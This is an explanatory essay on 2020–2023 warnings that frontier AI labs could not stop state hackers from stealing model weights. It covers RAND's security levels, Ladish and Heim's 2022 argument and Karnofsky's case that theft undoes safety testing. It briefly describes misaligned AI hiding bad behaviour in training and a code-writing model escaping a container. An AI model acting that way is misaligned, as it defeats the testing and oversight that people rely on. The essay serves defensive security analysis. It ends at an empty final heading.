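# Warnings that frontier AI labs were not secure enough, 2020 to 2023

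## Model weights, state attackers and who was writing about them

Between 2020 and 2023, a handful of people in and around the AI safety community began writing about computer security. The community is a loose network of researchers, funders and company staff who think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. These writers claimed that the frontier labs, the companies training the most capable AI models at the time, could not keep a determined government out of their systems. They came to worry most about the theft of a model's weights, which are a single file of numbers.

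### What there is to steal

A language model such as GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them. During training, the developer's computers run text through the model, measure how far off its prediction of the next word was, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this across an enormous body of text. Whatever the model learns is stored in the weights. When training ends, the weights are an ordinary computer file, and a copy works exactly as well as the original.

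Producing a model's weights costs far more than using them. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the nonprofit research organisation RAND (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights avoids that cost and needs only the model's architecture (the plan of how the weights fit together) and the computing power to run it. The thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights themselves, and RAND puts the cost of computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). At half a cent per thousand tokens, $78 million would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output.

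Estimates of the file's size vary widely. In a 2022 interview with the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Nova DasSarma, who looked after computing infrastructure and security at the AI company Anthropic, spoke of "a couple of gigabytes" that cost millions to produce. 80,000 Hours added in its notes to the episode that such models may run on an ordinary laptop. The largest models were already much bigger than that. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, which fill about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, and RAND estimates that GPT-4 takes up terabytes. Size matters to defenders because a transfer of terabytes is easier to notice and block.

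Someone who holds the weights also escapes the developer's supervision. Customers normally use a frontier model over the internet, on the developer's servers, where the developer can log requests, refuse some of them and close accounts. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, points out that monitoring is much harder when people run a model on their own machines. It was discussing weights that developers publish on purpose, but the same is true of stolen ones. A thief can also train the model further. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, stressed in a 2023 interview, included in 80,000 Hours' *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* (2025), that a thief gets the system without the training run and can then train out whatever good behaviour the developer put in. The thief does not get the developer's next model, so a stolen copy loses some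 of its value over time.

Labs also have secrets other than weights, such as a model's architecture, which many staff need to know and an engineer can memorise. Few people need to read the full weights, so a lab can keep them on a small number of guarded servers and let staff use the model without being able to copy it. That is partly why RAND chose to study weights. RAND's follow-up, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), covers research ideas, which sit in code, documents, chat messages and memory, and can leak in a conversation at a party. Its example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A thief can use stolen weights at once, with far fewer resources than it takes to train a model. A spy who had stolen this method before its publication would have had no model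 to run, but could have improved every model they trained from then on, provided they had the chips, data and engineers to train any.

The early texts did not clearly separate model weights from other targets. Jeffrey Ladish and Lennart Heim wrote in *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* (2022) about the intellectual property of AI developers in general, and counted chip suppliers and policy researchers among the likely targets.

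### Attackers, and a scale for defences

DasSarma sorted the attackers a lab should fear into three groups: individuals, including motivated people on its own staff; criminals and corporate spies out for money; and states. RAND's researchers later defined five classes of operation by the people, time and money behind each, and five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by which class a system can withstand. The table combines RAND's definitions, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce them, with a few of the defences RAND lists for each level.

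| Level | Attacker it should stop | Size of the operation | Examples of defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and mass attacks with no particular target | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights on servers only, never on laptops; outside security reviews |
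| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; insiders have far less, but start with access | Staff use the weights only through software that hinders copying; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, plus state infrastructure | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
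| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion, plus access built up over decades | Stored weights on a network with no outside connection; nobody enters unsupervised; eight independent layers |

The first two levels deal with attackers who take whatever is poorly secured. In a February talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish (2024) compares the ransomware and mass phishing of SL2 to a tax that every company pays. His example for SL3 is Lapsus$, a hacking group that deceived people to get its first access when it broke into the chip designer Nvidia in 2022. SL3 also covers insiders, whether employees, contractors or suppliers, because stopping them takes a similar investment to stopping criminal gangs, although the defences only partly overlap.

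States are the attackers at both of the top levels, SL4 and SL5, which differ in how badly the state wants the weights. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each mount more than 100 SL4-type operations a year and reserve the SL5 type for a handful of targets. Ladish gives the example of a company ranked 400th on China's list of targets, for which SL4 might be enough. State attackers also tend to have a stock of zero-days, software flaws that the maker has not yet discovered or fixed, so prompt updating does not protect against them. They can also combine hacking with bribery, planted job applicants and wiretaps.

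These levels are based on expert judgement rather than measured break-in rates. RAND interviewed 32 people from government, the security industry and the labs, who largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. RAND's definitions reflect this disagreement. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its class of attacker, whereas SL5 requires only that someone could plausibly claim the system can. An SL2 rating is therefore fairly firm, and much firmer than an SL4 rating.

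The scale is also newer than most of the warnings. RAND published an interim version in 2023 and the full study in 2024, so nobody writing in 2022 could have used it. It can still serve as a common measure if the earlier warnings are translated into its terms. When Ladish and Heim wrote that securing an AI project against a state was extremely difficult, they meant something like SL4 or SL5, but they did not distinguish a state's routine operations from its highest priorities, and it would be wrong to read that distinction into their text.

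### The labs as the writers saw them

The writers described the labs as research organisations whose security had not kept pace with their value. Ladish and Heim used GPT-3 as their typical case. The paper that introduced it had 31 authors, and each developer on such a project has a laptop and needs some access to the model. The project also relies on cloud servers, data-collection systems and an interface for outside customers. DasSarma said such labs are hard to lock down because every added defence makes it harder to iterate fast and collaborate. As she put it, "The most secure system is the one that you never turn on." Her remedies included keeping the organisation small, checking the backgrounds of new staff, limiting who could reach the weights directly, and raising an alert when, for example, someone in Nebraska opened the files of a company whose employees all worked in San Francisco.

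In his talk, Ladish recalls that Anthropic's whole security team in 2022 was himself and Ben Mann, one of the company's founders, both working part-time. He remembers it as a nervous position. This does not quite match 80,000 Hours' introduction of DasSarma that spring as the person responsible for information and computer security at Anthropic. Both accounts are probably true, since she was the lead systems architect, described her role as more on the infrastructure end, and may not have counted as a member of the security team. On either account, very few people were working on security.

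It is less clear how far this applies to other labs. Anthropic was about a year old. DeepMind belonged to Google and could presumably rely on its large security staff. An engineer who had worked at two of the big technology companies commented under Ladish and Heim's essay that the problem looked bad for everyone except governments and the largest security-minded firms. The engineer tentatively advised small organisations to rent Google's products instead of trying to build their own defences.

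### The writers and their ties

Before joining Anthropic, Ladish had been a security engineer at a software company, led security at a cryptocurrency firm and run his own consultancy. He left Anthropic in 2022 and went on to direct Palisade Research, which studies the offensive capabilities of AI systems, according to *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish* (2024), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP. Heim worked on AI hardware and policy at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). He had studied computer engineering and told readers that he had never held a full-time job in security. Both wrote that the views in their essay were their own and not their employers'. In his biographical note at the end of the essay, Ladish also mentioned that Anthropic's security team was hiring.

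DasSarma was at Anthropic throughout 2022, and had co-founded a nonprofit, Hofvarpnir Studios, to build a computing cluster for academics working on AI safety.

Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser both worked at Open Philanthropy, which has funded a large share of AI safety research. Neither was a security specialist, and Karnofsky said he was "not an expert at all" on security. He sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, and his wife, Daniela Amodei, is a co-founder and the president of Anthropic. Muehlhauser was on Anthropic's board by 2023. He also compiled a list of serious security breaches from which Ladish and Heim took some of their cases.

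The group was small, and its members read one another's drafts. Muehlhauser and Mann both commented on the 2022 essay before it appeared. RAND thanked Heim and Karnofsky for helping with its 2024 study, so even the common measure is partly the work of people who had issued the warnings. Agreement among these writers is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be. However, Ladish and DasSarma had seen a lab's defences from the inside, as few other people writing in public had, and employees don't obviously benefit from announcing that companies like their own are easy to steal from.

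### The main texts

Zabel and Muehlhauser (2019) wrote a forerunner of these warnings, the post *Information security careers for GCR reduction* (GCR stands for global catastrophic risk). They urged people worried about AI and engineered pandemics to train in security.

Very little followed in the next two years. Most of this discussion took place on or around the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to work out how to do the most good. The forum's *Information security* page lists 11 posts from 2020 and 2021, and none has the security of AI labs as its stated subject. The closest are two career guides that treat information security as one option among many. Labs may have discussed the problem privately, but almost all of the public argument dates from 2022 and 2023.

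- June 2020: 80,000 Hours, in *Some promising career ideas beyond 80,000 Hours' priority paths*, suggests that information security might be as promising as its top recommendations, and adds that it has not investigated the field much.
- June 2021: Karnofsky's *My current impressions on career choice for longtermists* (2021) includes information security among the aptitudes a person could build. Longtermists are people who give great weight to the distant future.
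- May 2022: Ladish and Heim publish their essay, the first in the period to make the case about AI developers at length.
- June 2022: 80,000 Hours releases the DasSarma interview, which it had recorded on 31 March.
- December 2022: Karnofsky publishes *Racing Through a Minefield*, an essay on how a careful AI developer should behave when others are less careful, with security as part of the answer.
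- January 2023: 80,000 Hours posts a full review of information security as a career.
- February 2023: Karnofsky's *Jobs that can help with the most important century* appears on the Forum.
- April 2023: 80,000 Hours' *Why we’re adding information security to our list of priority career paths* (2023) promotes the field to the organisation's top tier. In the same month Muehlhauser publishes *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, which includes security requirements for frontier models.
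- July 2023: 80,000 Hours interviews Karnofsky, who calls security both important and underrated.
- Late 2023: RAND publishes the interim version of its study of model weights.

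## The 2022 argument that AI labs could not keep out state attackers

Ladish and Heim presented their May 2022 essay as a follow-up to Zabel and Muehlhauser's 2019 post on security careers. The essay focused on the organisations that security specialists would defend, chiefly companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. Ladish and Heim thought these companies would need more than ordinary good security.

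They made their case in short bullet points, which can be rearranged as five premises and a conclusion:

1. Capable attackers, including states, are likely to target the organisations that develop AGI, and their suppliers too.
2. An AI project built the way GPT-3 was has a huge attack surface, meaning all the points at which an attacker could try to get in.
3. Securing systems this complex is extremely difficult, and most past attempts have failed even when the stakes were large.
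4. The security measures in place today are insufficient.
5. More effort would still reduce the risk.

Conclusion: AI labs should make an extraordinary effort on security, and they should start now.

The essay states the first four premises in nearly these words and mostly implies the fifth. Ladish and Heim thought the investment was worth making, but they did not estimate how much protection it would provide. They saw the problem as urgent because they believed a theft could put powerful AI in the hands of less careful people. A reader who doubts that can still accept that the labs were easy to break into.

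### Why a state would want to break in

One of the three reasons Ladish and Heim gave was military. The United States, China, Russia, Israel and others were already behaving as if AI would improve their drones, submarine and missile detection, and hacking tools, and Chinese hackers had stolen drone designs from American companies. Language models might have military uses too. By their account, China had used automated propaganda against Taiwan's elections in 2018, so it could plausibly want something like GPT-3. Models that write code, such as OpenAI's Codex and DeepMind's AlphaCode, might help with hacking.

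Another reason is money. AI companies had raised $216.6 billion in investment, and stealing a competitor's work is especially attractive where the theft is hard to detect or punish. This is probably the safest of the three reasons, because a government can want valuable trade secrets whatever it thinks about AGI. But it doesn't single out the labs that Ladish and Heim were worried about, since a spy agency interested only in commercial value could choose from many other AI companies. The pair estimated that companies specifically pursuing AGI had raised "at least a couple of billion", which could be as little as one per cent of the total.

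The reason that concerned them most was that a state might come to see AGI itself as a strategic technology and fear that a rival would get there first, as happened with nuclear weapons. The arguments for this view were public, so generals could have read them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had discussed the strategic side of AGI in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. However, the essay contains no evidence that any government held this view in 2022.

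Ladish and Heim acknowledged that whether states target AI labs depends on how governments perceive AI. A state might steal a model that turns out to be useless to it, or ignore one that would have changed the balance of power. If governments thought AGI was too far off to matter, they might leave the AGI labs alone. Still, Ladish and Heim expected the labs to build increasingly useful products on the way to AGI, some of which would touch on things states already care about. That seems reasonable, but their claim that states would increasingly target the labs was a forecast, and they did not claim to know of an attack on one.

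How hard a state tries also matters. In his 2024 interview on AXRP, Ladish said that the leading states can hack almost anything if they spend enough, but that they have to choose their targets. A zero-day for the Chrome browser might cost a million dollars, and once someone notices the attack, Google fixes the flaw and the attacker has to find another. The 2022 essay makes a fair argument that states would be interested in AI labs. It supports the further claim, that states would use their best tools against the labs, only with the possibility that they would come to see AGI as a strategic prize.

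Ladish and Heim thought the danger extended beyond the labs. States often spy on organizations by breaking into their suppliers, so the companies that provide a lab's computing power and software are a way in. These companies are also worth stealing from in their own right, for example by a country that export bans have cut off from advanced chips. Ladish and Heim also named researchers in AI governance, Heim's own field, who might attract spies if a state thought they had inside information about systems under development. This last point is conjecture, and they worded it as such ("may also be targets").

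### How many ways in there are

Ladish and Heim use GPT-3, whose paper has 31 authors, as their running example of a lab's attack surface. They start with the developers' laptops, any of which might be running a browser plugin that steals source code or antivirus software that quietly sends files elsewhere. The developers' code mostly runs on rented cloud servers, where the cloud company's own systems may have a flaw, or the lab may have set up its part badly or installed vulnerable software. The attack surface also includes the systems for collecting and cleaning data, for training and testing models, and for giving outside customers access.

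A lab's systems depend on software that other people wrote. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers, has over 20 million lines of code, and no lab will read them all. In his 2024 talk, Ladish also named as risks the outside developers who maintain software libraries and the servers that host those libraries. A lab can isolate parts of its systems so that one break-in doesn't expose everything, but he thought this was quite difficult to do well.

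Ladish and Heim considered staff generally the weakest part of any system. An attacker can trick them into giving up a password, take over the phone number that receives their login codes, or talk the help desk into resetting an account. DasSarma agreed in her 80,000 Hours interview that social attacks work best. Her example was a stranger at a party who befriends an employee, gets let into the building and plugs in a USB stick. She said the people with the most access are often the hardest to fool, but an attacker can start with someone in operations or a building guard who uses the company wifi.

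This is the best-argued part of the essay. Readers can check that each component it lists is real and could fail. But the list does not show that AI labs are worse off than other technology companies. When the host of AXRP suggested that this was a general problem of corporate security, Ladish agreed, saying that it comes from having a lot of engineers, servers and infrastructure and is not intrinsic to AI. DasSarma gave 80,000 Hours one example that is more specific to AI. Developers test code-writing models by running the code they produce, and she said a common industry setup for this isolated the code poorly. A lab using it could end up running a model's untested programs on a machine with network access.

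The list also leaves out what an attacker would find at each point of entry. A developer's laptop probably holds source code, documents and messages, but it may not contain the weights or any way to copy them. Ladish and Heim were not writing about weights in particular, so the difference mattered little to them, but it matters to anyone who uses the essay as an argument about weights. The 31 authors are much better evidence that code will leak than that weights will. By 2024 Ladish was making this distinction himself, saying on AXRP that source code was easier to steal than weights and plausibly more important.

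The essay also did not sort attack methods by who could use them, though some are open to a clever teenager and others only to an intelligence service. RAND's 2024 study, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, later did this. The study distinguishes 38 kinds of attack and estimates how feasible each one is for different classes of attacker, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study.

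### Whether anyone can secure a system like this

Ladish and Heim thought that protecting an AI project from criminals was difficult but not extraordinarily so, and that protecting it from a state was extremely difficult. They supported this by claiming that most attempts to secure comparably complex systems have failed. Alongside this claim they named one failure, the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, without elaborating. Later in the essay they described three recent incidents (iPhone spyware sold to governments, the 2020 takeover of celebrities' Twitter accounts and the Lapsus$ theft from Nvidia) and linked to Muehlhauser's longer list.

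The word "most" makes this a claim about a proportion, which a list of breaches can't support however long it is, because it leaves out the systems that held. The three incidents also fit the argument poorly. Ladish and Heim believed that teenagers were probably behind the Twitter case and possibly the Nvidia one, and that good security practices could have stopped these attacks or made them much more expensive. If so, the two cases show companies neglecting fairly ordinary precautions, but provide little evidence about whether a company that did everything right could keep out a state.

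DasSarma was more pessimistic about Nvidia. In her 80,000 Hours interview, she said the company probably could not have prevented the theft. Nvidia was so large that she thought it lucky nothing similar had happened sooner, and she added that perhaps it had and nobody knew. On her reading, the case supports the premise better than the essay suggests.

Her interview is also a better guide to what the best defences could do, because she and the host, Rob Wiblin, looked for systems that had not failed. Wiblin first suggested that no method could reliably stop a really advanced, well-funded adversary from stealing data. "I think that's kind of right," she said. (The 80,000 Hours episode summary is blunter, calling the state of the art "nowhere near good enough".) Her example was an iPhone attack that required no action from the victim. An organisation could have defended itself by giving phones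 no access to anything valuable, or by not having phones. Neither is easy for an organisation above a certain size unless it takes security very seriously.

Wiblin then brought up the master keys that help secure the internet's domain name system. He had seen a video about them. The keys sit in a guarded vault, inside a metal cage that blocks radio signals, and six of nine keyholders must be present to open it. As far as either knew, nobody had ever stolen the keys. DasSarma pointed out that they are a very small and very valuable piece of information, and that most other assets would be harder to protect this way. Wiblin added that their keepers only need to take them out occasionally.

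Software developers do sometimes work under similar conditions. DasSarma told 80,000 Hours about secure facilities where some of the US military's software is written. They have armed guards and metal detectors, and staff cannot bring devices in or take code out. This is very inconvenient because developers rely on online manuals and software libraries. The facility needs its own copies, and each copy could contain something malicious. A determined state might also have planted someone inside. Even complete separation from the internet does not guarantee security. DasSarma cited Stuxnet, the virus that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges on an isolated network.

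A company that sells access to its model over the internet can't work like this. The best compromise DasSarma could suggest was to do the development in a more secure building, keep the servers in a room with only a fibre connection to the outside, and pass all traffic through a small gatekeeper program. Ideally, the lab would formally verify the gatekeeper, which means proving mathematically that no input can make it misbehave. Programmers have done this for some small programs, but it gets much harder as a program grows because the possible combinations of inputs multiply, and few large programs have been verified.

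This comparison supports the premise better than the essay's list of breaches does. People can guard a secret that is small and seldom used, but engineers and customers use the weights of a commercial model all day, on machines that have to be networked. A lab therefore faces a trade-off between security and getting its work done, and in 2022 nobody in this discussion could name an organisation that had solved it for something like a frontier model.

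Wiblin's most hopeful example was the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence agency, an obvious target that, as far as he knew, nobody had broken into. DasSarma credited its staff, who inspect the traffic going in and out and try to break into the agency's own systems, and its power to have intruders arrested. But in his 2024 talk, Ladish listed the NSA among government bodies that had been hacked. He told AXRP that he could not confidently name any organisation that was safe from the top states at their most determined, though some intelligence agencies might be.

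Ladish also doubted that anyone outside government could know whether defences against state attackers were working. An engineer who keeps servers running can measure how often they go down. Ladish said that at Anthropic he kept adding defences but had no comparable way to check them, because a good enough attacker leaves no trace. When he compared leaked NSA target lists with publicly known break-ins, many of the targets did not appear among the break-ins. A lab's statement that it has seen no state attack is therefore less reassuring, since the lab may be unable to detect one. The uncertainty is also a problem for the premise, because nobody has counted the attacks that good defences stopped.

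DasSarma said that "if we were to produce AGI in our kitchen, it would be stolen," but she was talking about the defences of that moment. Given more years, she told 80,000 Hours, labs could build formally verified systems that would withstand such attacks, and she thought computer security had improved over time even though there was more to attack. She also recommended assuming that any sufficiently valuable information will be stolen, but as a habit that makes people careful about what they build, not as a forecast. She would not put the chance of someone stealing control of her nonprofit's computing cluster within a year above 50 per cent.

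### What the labs had in place

Ladish and Heim gave only half a sentence to their one criticism of the labs, that current measures were insufficient. They did not describe any lab's defences or compare any organisations. Ladish presumably knew more about Anthropic's defences than he could publish, but he disclosed only in 2024 how small its security team had been, so readers in 2022 had to take his word that the measures were insufficient.

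In her interview, published a month later, DasSarma told 80,000 Hours that Anthropic gave its staff company-controlled computers and checked their identity every time they opened something, whereas older companies tend to trust anyone on the office network. Staff signed in once to reach many services, so they did not need a separate password for each. Anthropic had started during the pandemic with people working from home, which had pushed it towards identity checks because there was no shared office network to trust. She said she would not be surprised if stronger models eventually led to the end of some of that remote work.

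These are sensible precautions, and on RAND's later scale they look closest to SL1 or SL2. They would do little about an unknown flaw in the operating system or a spy on the staff, and DasSarma did not claim otherwise. When Wiblin distinguished ordinary attacks from those of the best Russian hackers, she said that the aim against the ordinary kind was to put up enough obstacles that the attacker moves on to someone else. That works on criminals, who can make money from almost any company, but a government that wants a frontier model has only a few places to get one. Anthropic may have had other defences that she did not disclose, and one company's practices are weak evidence about the rest. But together with the size of the team, the precautions she described make the judgement about Anthropic believable. Neither the essay nor the interview contains comparable details about OpenAI or DeepMind.

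Security that cannot stop a state attacker may still delay one. Wiblin asked DasSarma whether labs should avoid training models that would be disastrous if they leaked. She agreed that this was a reason not to train them, but she expected people to build them regardless. She worked on defences because she thought a lab that notices an attack in progress has a better chance of "keeping things contained longer". Karnofsky made a similar point in his 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours: better security might not stop a state, but it could force the state to spend more money, take more risk and wait several more months, by which time the lab might have a better model. The 2022 essay lacked this more modest goal, which makes the fifth premise much easier to defend because security no longer has to be perfect to be worthwhile. Whether a delay of some months justifies an *extraordinary* effort depends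 on how much harm a theft would do.

### What Ladish and Heim asked for

Ladish and Heim's requests were surprisingly mild. They asked people working on AI safety and governance to take security seriously straight away, because it is hard to add to an organisation later. They recommended starting with up-to-date devices and software, end-to-end encryption and strong multifactor authentication. They called training and background checks essential because people are usually the weak point. They warned that robust security would require investment and difficult trade-offs, but did not specify the trade-offs. Their general standard was that strategically important companies should be about as secure as national governments.

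They wrote that they could make many more specific recommendations but preferred to stress awareness of the threat and investment in secure infrastructure over "any specific control". They invited organisations that wanted help to get in touch, and said a second post would cover careers in security.

They also wanted AI safety researchers to learn what the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the security mindset, which means examining a system as an intelligent opponent would, looking for weaknesses its designers never imagined. Their example of failing at it is a researcher who worries that a code-writing model might be dangerous, runs it in a Docker container (a common tool for keeping programs apart) and considers the problem solved. The opponent in this example is the model itself, so the advice is separate from keeping out foreign spies, though the two require some of the same skills.

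The 2022 essay's argument was about the most capable hackers in the world, but the updates, encryption and multifactor authentication it recommended mainly stop opportunists. Of its recommendations, only background checks are aimed at something a state in particular might do, which is to plant a spy. Part of the reason must be that the audience included small research groups that lacked even basic security. Nor had anybody yet published a plan for defending an AI lab against states. When AXRP asked Ladish in 2024 how much of the gap the labs could close with existing best practice, he offered what he called a pretty wild guess that security staff at an ordinary company could get a lab about 20 per cent of the way and Google's best people perhaps 70 per cent, while the rest would take new research. A lab manager convinced by the 2022 essay would have known to spend a lot more on security,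 but would have had little idea what to spend it on.

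## The argument that weight theft would undo safety work

Ladish and Heim feared that a theft would put powerful AI in careless hands, but they wrote little about what would happen next. Karnofsky said more in *Racing through a minefield* (2022), which condenses a longer post he wrote for the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. In both, he was mainly asking what a company should do if it is about to build extremely powerful AI and can't tell whether it is safe. He gave theft only a few sentences in the essay, so readers have to piece together the case for worrying about it from the rest.

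### Why a careful lab needs a lead

Karnofsky assumes that AI able to do practically everything people do to advance science and technology may arrive this century, perhaps soon. He also assumes that such AI could be misaligned, meaning it pursues aims nobody meant to give it, and that the misalignment may be hard to detect. A developer who penalises bad behaviour in training might only teach the system to hide it until nobody can stop the system.

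A company in this position might cause a global catastrophe by deploying its system in a hurry, but if it holds back, somebody less careful may deploy a similar one. Karnofsky called these action risk and inaction risk in a companion post from that August, *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (2022). They explain the minefield metaphor, in which every player wants to be in front, anyone who runs may set off a mine, and a single mine endangers them all.

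Karnofsky divided developers into cautious ones, who take the risk of misaligned AI very seriously, and incautious ones, who don't. He hoped the cautious developers would always have enough combined power to stop the incautious ones from deploying misaligned AI, or to stop that AI from causing a catastrophe. He thought they would probably need powerful AI of their own to find and fix security holes, watch for dangerous projects and help with safety research. If they gave up building AI altogether, the incautious developers would end up with the stronger systems.

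A lead therefore gives a careful lab time to test a system before anyone else has one like it. For a period afterwards, the most powerful AI in the world is one that somebody has checked.

The longer post follows a fictional company called Magma through both periods. Before Magma has a system that is both powerful and safe, a thief could steal an unsafe one and deploy it with little further effort. Once it has one, Magma tries to keep its safe systems ahead of everyone else's, and a theft would reduce that advantage. For the scenario, Karnofsky assumed that Magma had more than six months, but less than two years, before anyone else was likely to deploy something comparable.

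The argument holds even if safety is easy to achieve. Karnofsky thought the situation would be nerve-wracking even if building a safe system took only about 10 per cent more effort than building a dangerous one, because so many developers might skip the extra work. A thief who copies the weights before the lab has done that work gets the dangerous version for almost nothing.

### Why a lab would underpay for security

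Karnofsky doubted that commercial incentives would produce enough protection. He wrote that a business needs reasonable security against hackers, but not necessarily enough to withstand a state that puts serious resources into stealing its intellectual property.

He did not explain why, but it is probably because the lab bears only part of the loss. If a foreign intelligence service copies a model and uses it at home, the lab still has its own copy and most of its customers, while the risk of a catastrophe falls on everybody. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Ladish and Heim's essay expected companies to insure themselves against model theft fairly cheaply, since film studios already spend hundreds of millions of dollars on files that are easy to copy. Someone in the same discussion noted that such a policy would cover the company's financial losses, but that nobody is likely to sell insurance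 against existential risk. In his 2024 talk, Ladish said he thought the cost of the highest level of security gave companies the wrong incentives.

This reasoning is weaker where a state passes what it steals to the lab's competitors, because the lab then has a commercial reason to resist the state too. Its losses would still be smaller than the total losses to society.

### An example with invented numbers

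None of these writers put numbers on the argument, so the numbers below are invented to show how it works.

Suppose a careful lab finishes training a powerful model at month 0 and plans four months of safety testing before using it for anything important. Its nearest rival does no safety testing and would finish an equally good model of its own at month 12. If the rival steals the weights instead, it needs one month to get the copy running.

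| When the rival copies the weights | When it has a model in use | Time it saves | Where the careful lab is by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Month 12, with its own model | None | Finished testing eight months ago |
| Month 0, before testing | Month 1 | 11 months | Three months of testing to go |
| Month 2, during testing | Month 3 | 9 months | One month of testing to go |
| Month 6, after testing | Month 7 | 5 months | Finished testing three months ago |

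Without a theft, the lab has eight months to itself after the tests. If the tests reveal a serious fault, the lab can repair the model and still have time for two more full rounds of testing. If they go well, it can use the model for work on security holes or safety research, or take its results to governments.

A theft at month 0 leaves the lab with only bad options. It can squeeze four months of tests into one and use a model it has barely checked, finish the tests while the rival has the only such model in use for three months, or ask a government to stop the rival. The lab has these options only if it knows about the theft. If it doesn't, it will still be testing at month 1, believing it has another eleven months before anyone catches up.

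At month 2, the lab is halfway through the tests and may know about some faults in the model that the rival doesn't. It could warn the rival, but the rival, having stolen the model, might well suspect a trick. The lab would also be under great pressure to skip the remaining tests.

By month 6 the tests are over. The lab has still lost five of the eight months when it would have been the only one with such a model, but it has had three months to use the model. The rival now gets the repaired version, which could be better or worse for everyone else, depending on what the rival wants to do with it.

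In the same example, even delaying the theft would help. If better defences put it off from month 0 to month 6, the lab would finish testing three months before the rival has the model, instead of three months after. In his July 2023 interview, *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), Karnofsky valued such delays because he expected very powerful systems to get a lot done in a few months.

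### What the result depends on

The harm from a theft depends on how soon the rival would have caught up anyway. A rival only two months behind will have its own model before the tests end whether it steals or not, and a theft at month 0 saves it one month. Theft does the most damage to a lab with a long lead. It does less if another careless company would finish a similar model at month 5 without stealing anything. In that case, the lab would have had only one month to spare after testing even without the theft, and the theft brings the first careless use forward by four months instead of eleven. Karnofsky's scenario mostly rules this out by giving Magma a lead over everyone.

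The thief's computing power also matters, because it limits how many copies of the model can work at once. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, Karnofsky argued that AI could be dangerous without being smarter than people, because there could be so many copies of it, and they could find ways to run even more. By the same reasoning, a thief with few chips is less dangerous. If the lab can run 100,000 copies and the thief 5,000 (again, invented numbers), the lab still has twenty times the workforce. Karnofsky wrote that defence works only if the safe systems, together with the people and resources behind them, are at least as powerful in total as the unsafe ones. In the longer post, he allowed that this might not be enough, because if attack is much easier than defence, dangerous systems could cause a catastrophe even when the safe ones have several times their resources.

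A stolen model also becomes outdated once the lab starts using a better one. Suppose the lab finishes a better model at month 9, tests it for four months as well, and starts using it at month 13. A rival that stole the earlier model at month 6 is level with the lab's tested models from month 7 to month 13. Without the theft, the rival would have been level for only one month. If the lab skipped the second round of tests, it would pull ahead again at month 9, so those tests keep the stolen copy competitive for four months longer.

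A stolen model normally goes out of date sooner when AI progress is faster, but this may change once models can do AI research themselves, because the thief can then use the stolen model to develop its successor. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) includes information security among four minimum safeguards for developers whose AI agents do AI development or greatly speed it up.

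The thief's carelessness is the least certain of these quantities. Karnofsky wrote only that whoever steals a system "could be much less cautious" than its builder. Willingness to steal is weak evidence of this, since a government that spies on everyone may still fear losing control of an AI system. If the rival in the example steals the model at month 0 but runs the same four months of tests, it starts using the model at month 5, one month after the lab finishes testing, and nobody has used an untested model.

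Still, there are reasons to expect a thief to do worse. It may lack both the lab's training records and the staff who know the model's quirks, so the same amount of testing would probably find less. It would also be in a hurry to use the copy before the lab's next model overtakes it. It seems fair to say that a thief would probably be less careful, but the writers did not establish anything stronger.

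The argument also depends on the victim being careful. Karnofsky told Wiblin that an AI company focused on profit, speed and winning could do a lot of harm. Wiblin pointed out that people were trying to put each of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in the lead, but that they couldn't all lead. Someone who thinks the leading labs are careless will expect a theft to undo less safety work, though it would still add another careless developer.

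### Three harms that are easy to confuse

A theft could speed up the AI race, let someone misuse a model that follows instructions, or let someone carelessly use a model that doesn't. The essays tend to treat these harms as one, but a reader can accept any one of the three arguments and reject the others.

#### A faster race

Ladish and Heim claimed that keeping advanced attackers out could reduce existential risk partly by "decreasing competitive pressures" on the organisations developing AGI. They did not explain how, but Karnofsky's essay suggests a mechanism. He imagined two companies, A and B, that would both love to move slowly but fear the other will get there first. If A believes that B can copy its work at any time, A cannot count on keeping its lead and has less reason to spend months of it on testing.

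This harm depends on what the lab believes, because fear of theft can speed the lab up even if nobody steals anything, while a theft it never notices speeds up only the thief. Fear of theft could also slow the race down. A commenter on LessWrong wondered whether the risk would make companies less willing to spend money on large models, since thieves would soon erode any advantage. Spending on training kept rising after 2022, so any such deterrent was probably weak, but nobody in this discussion had evidence that fear of theft was making labs hurry either.

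#### Misuse of a well-behaved model

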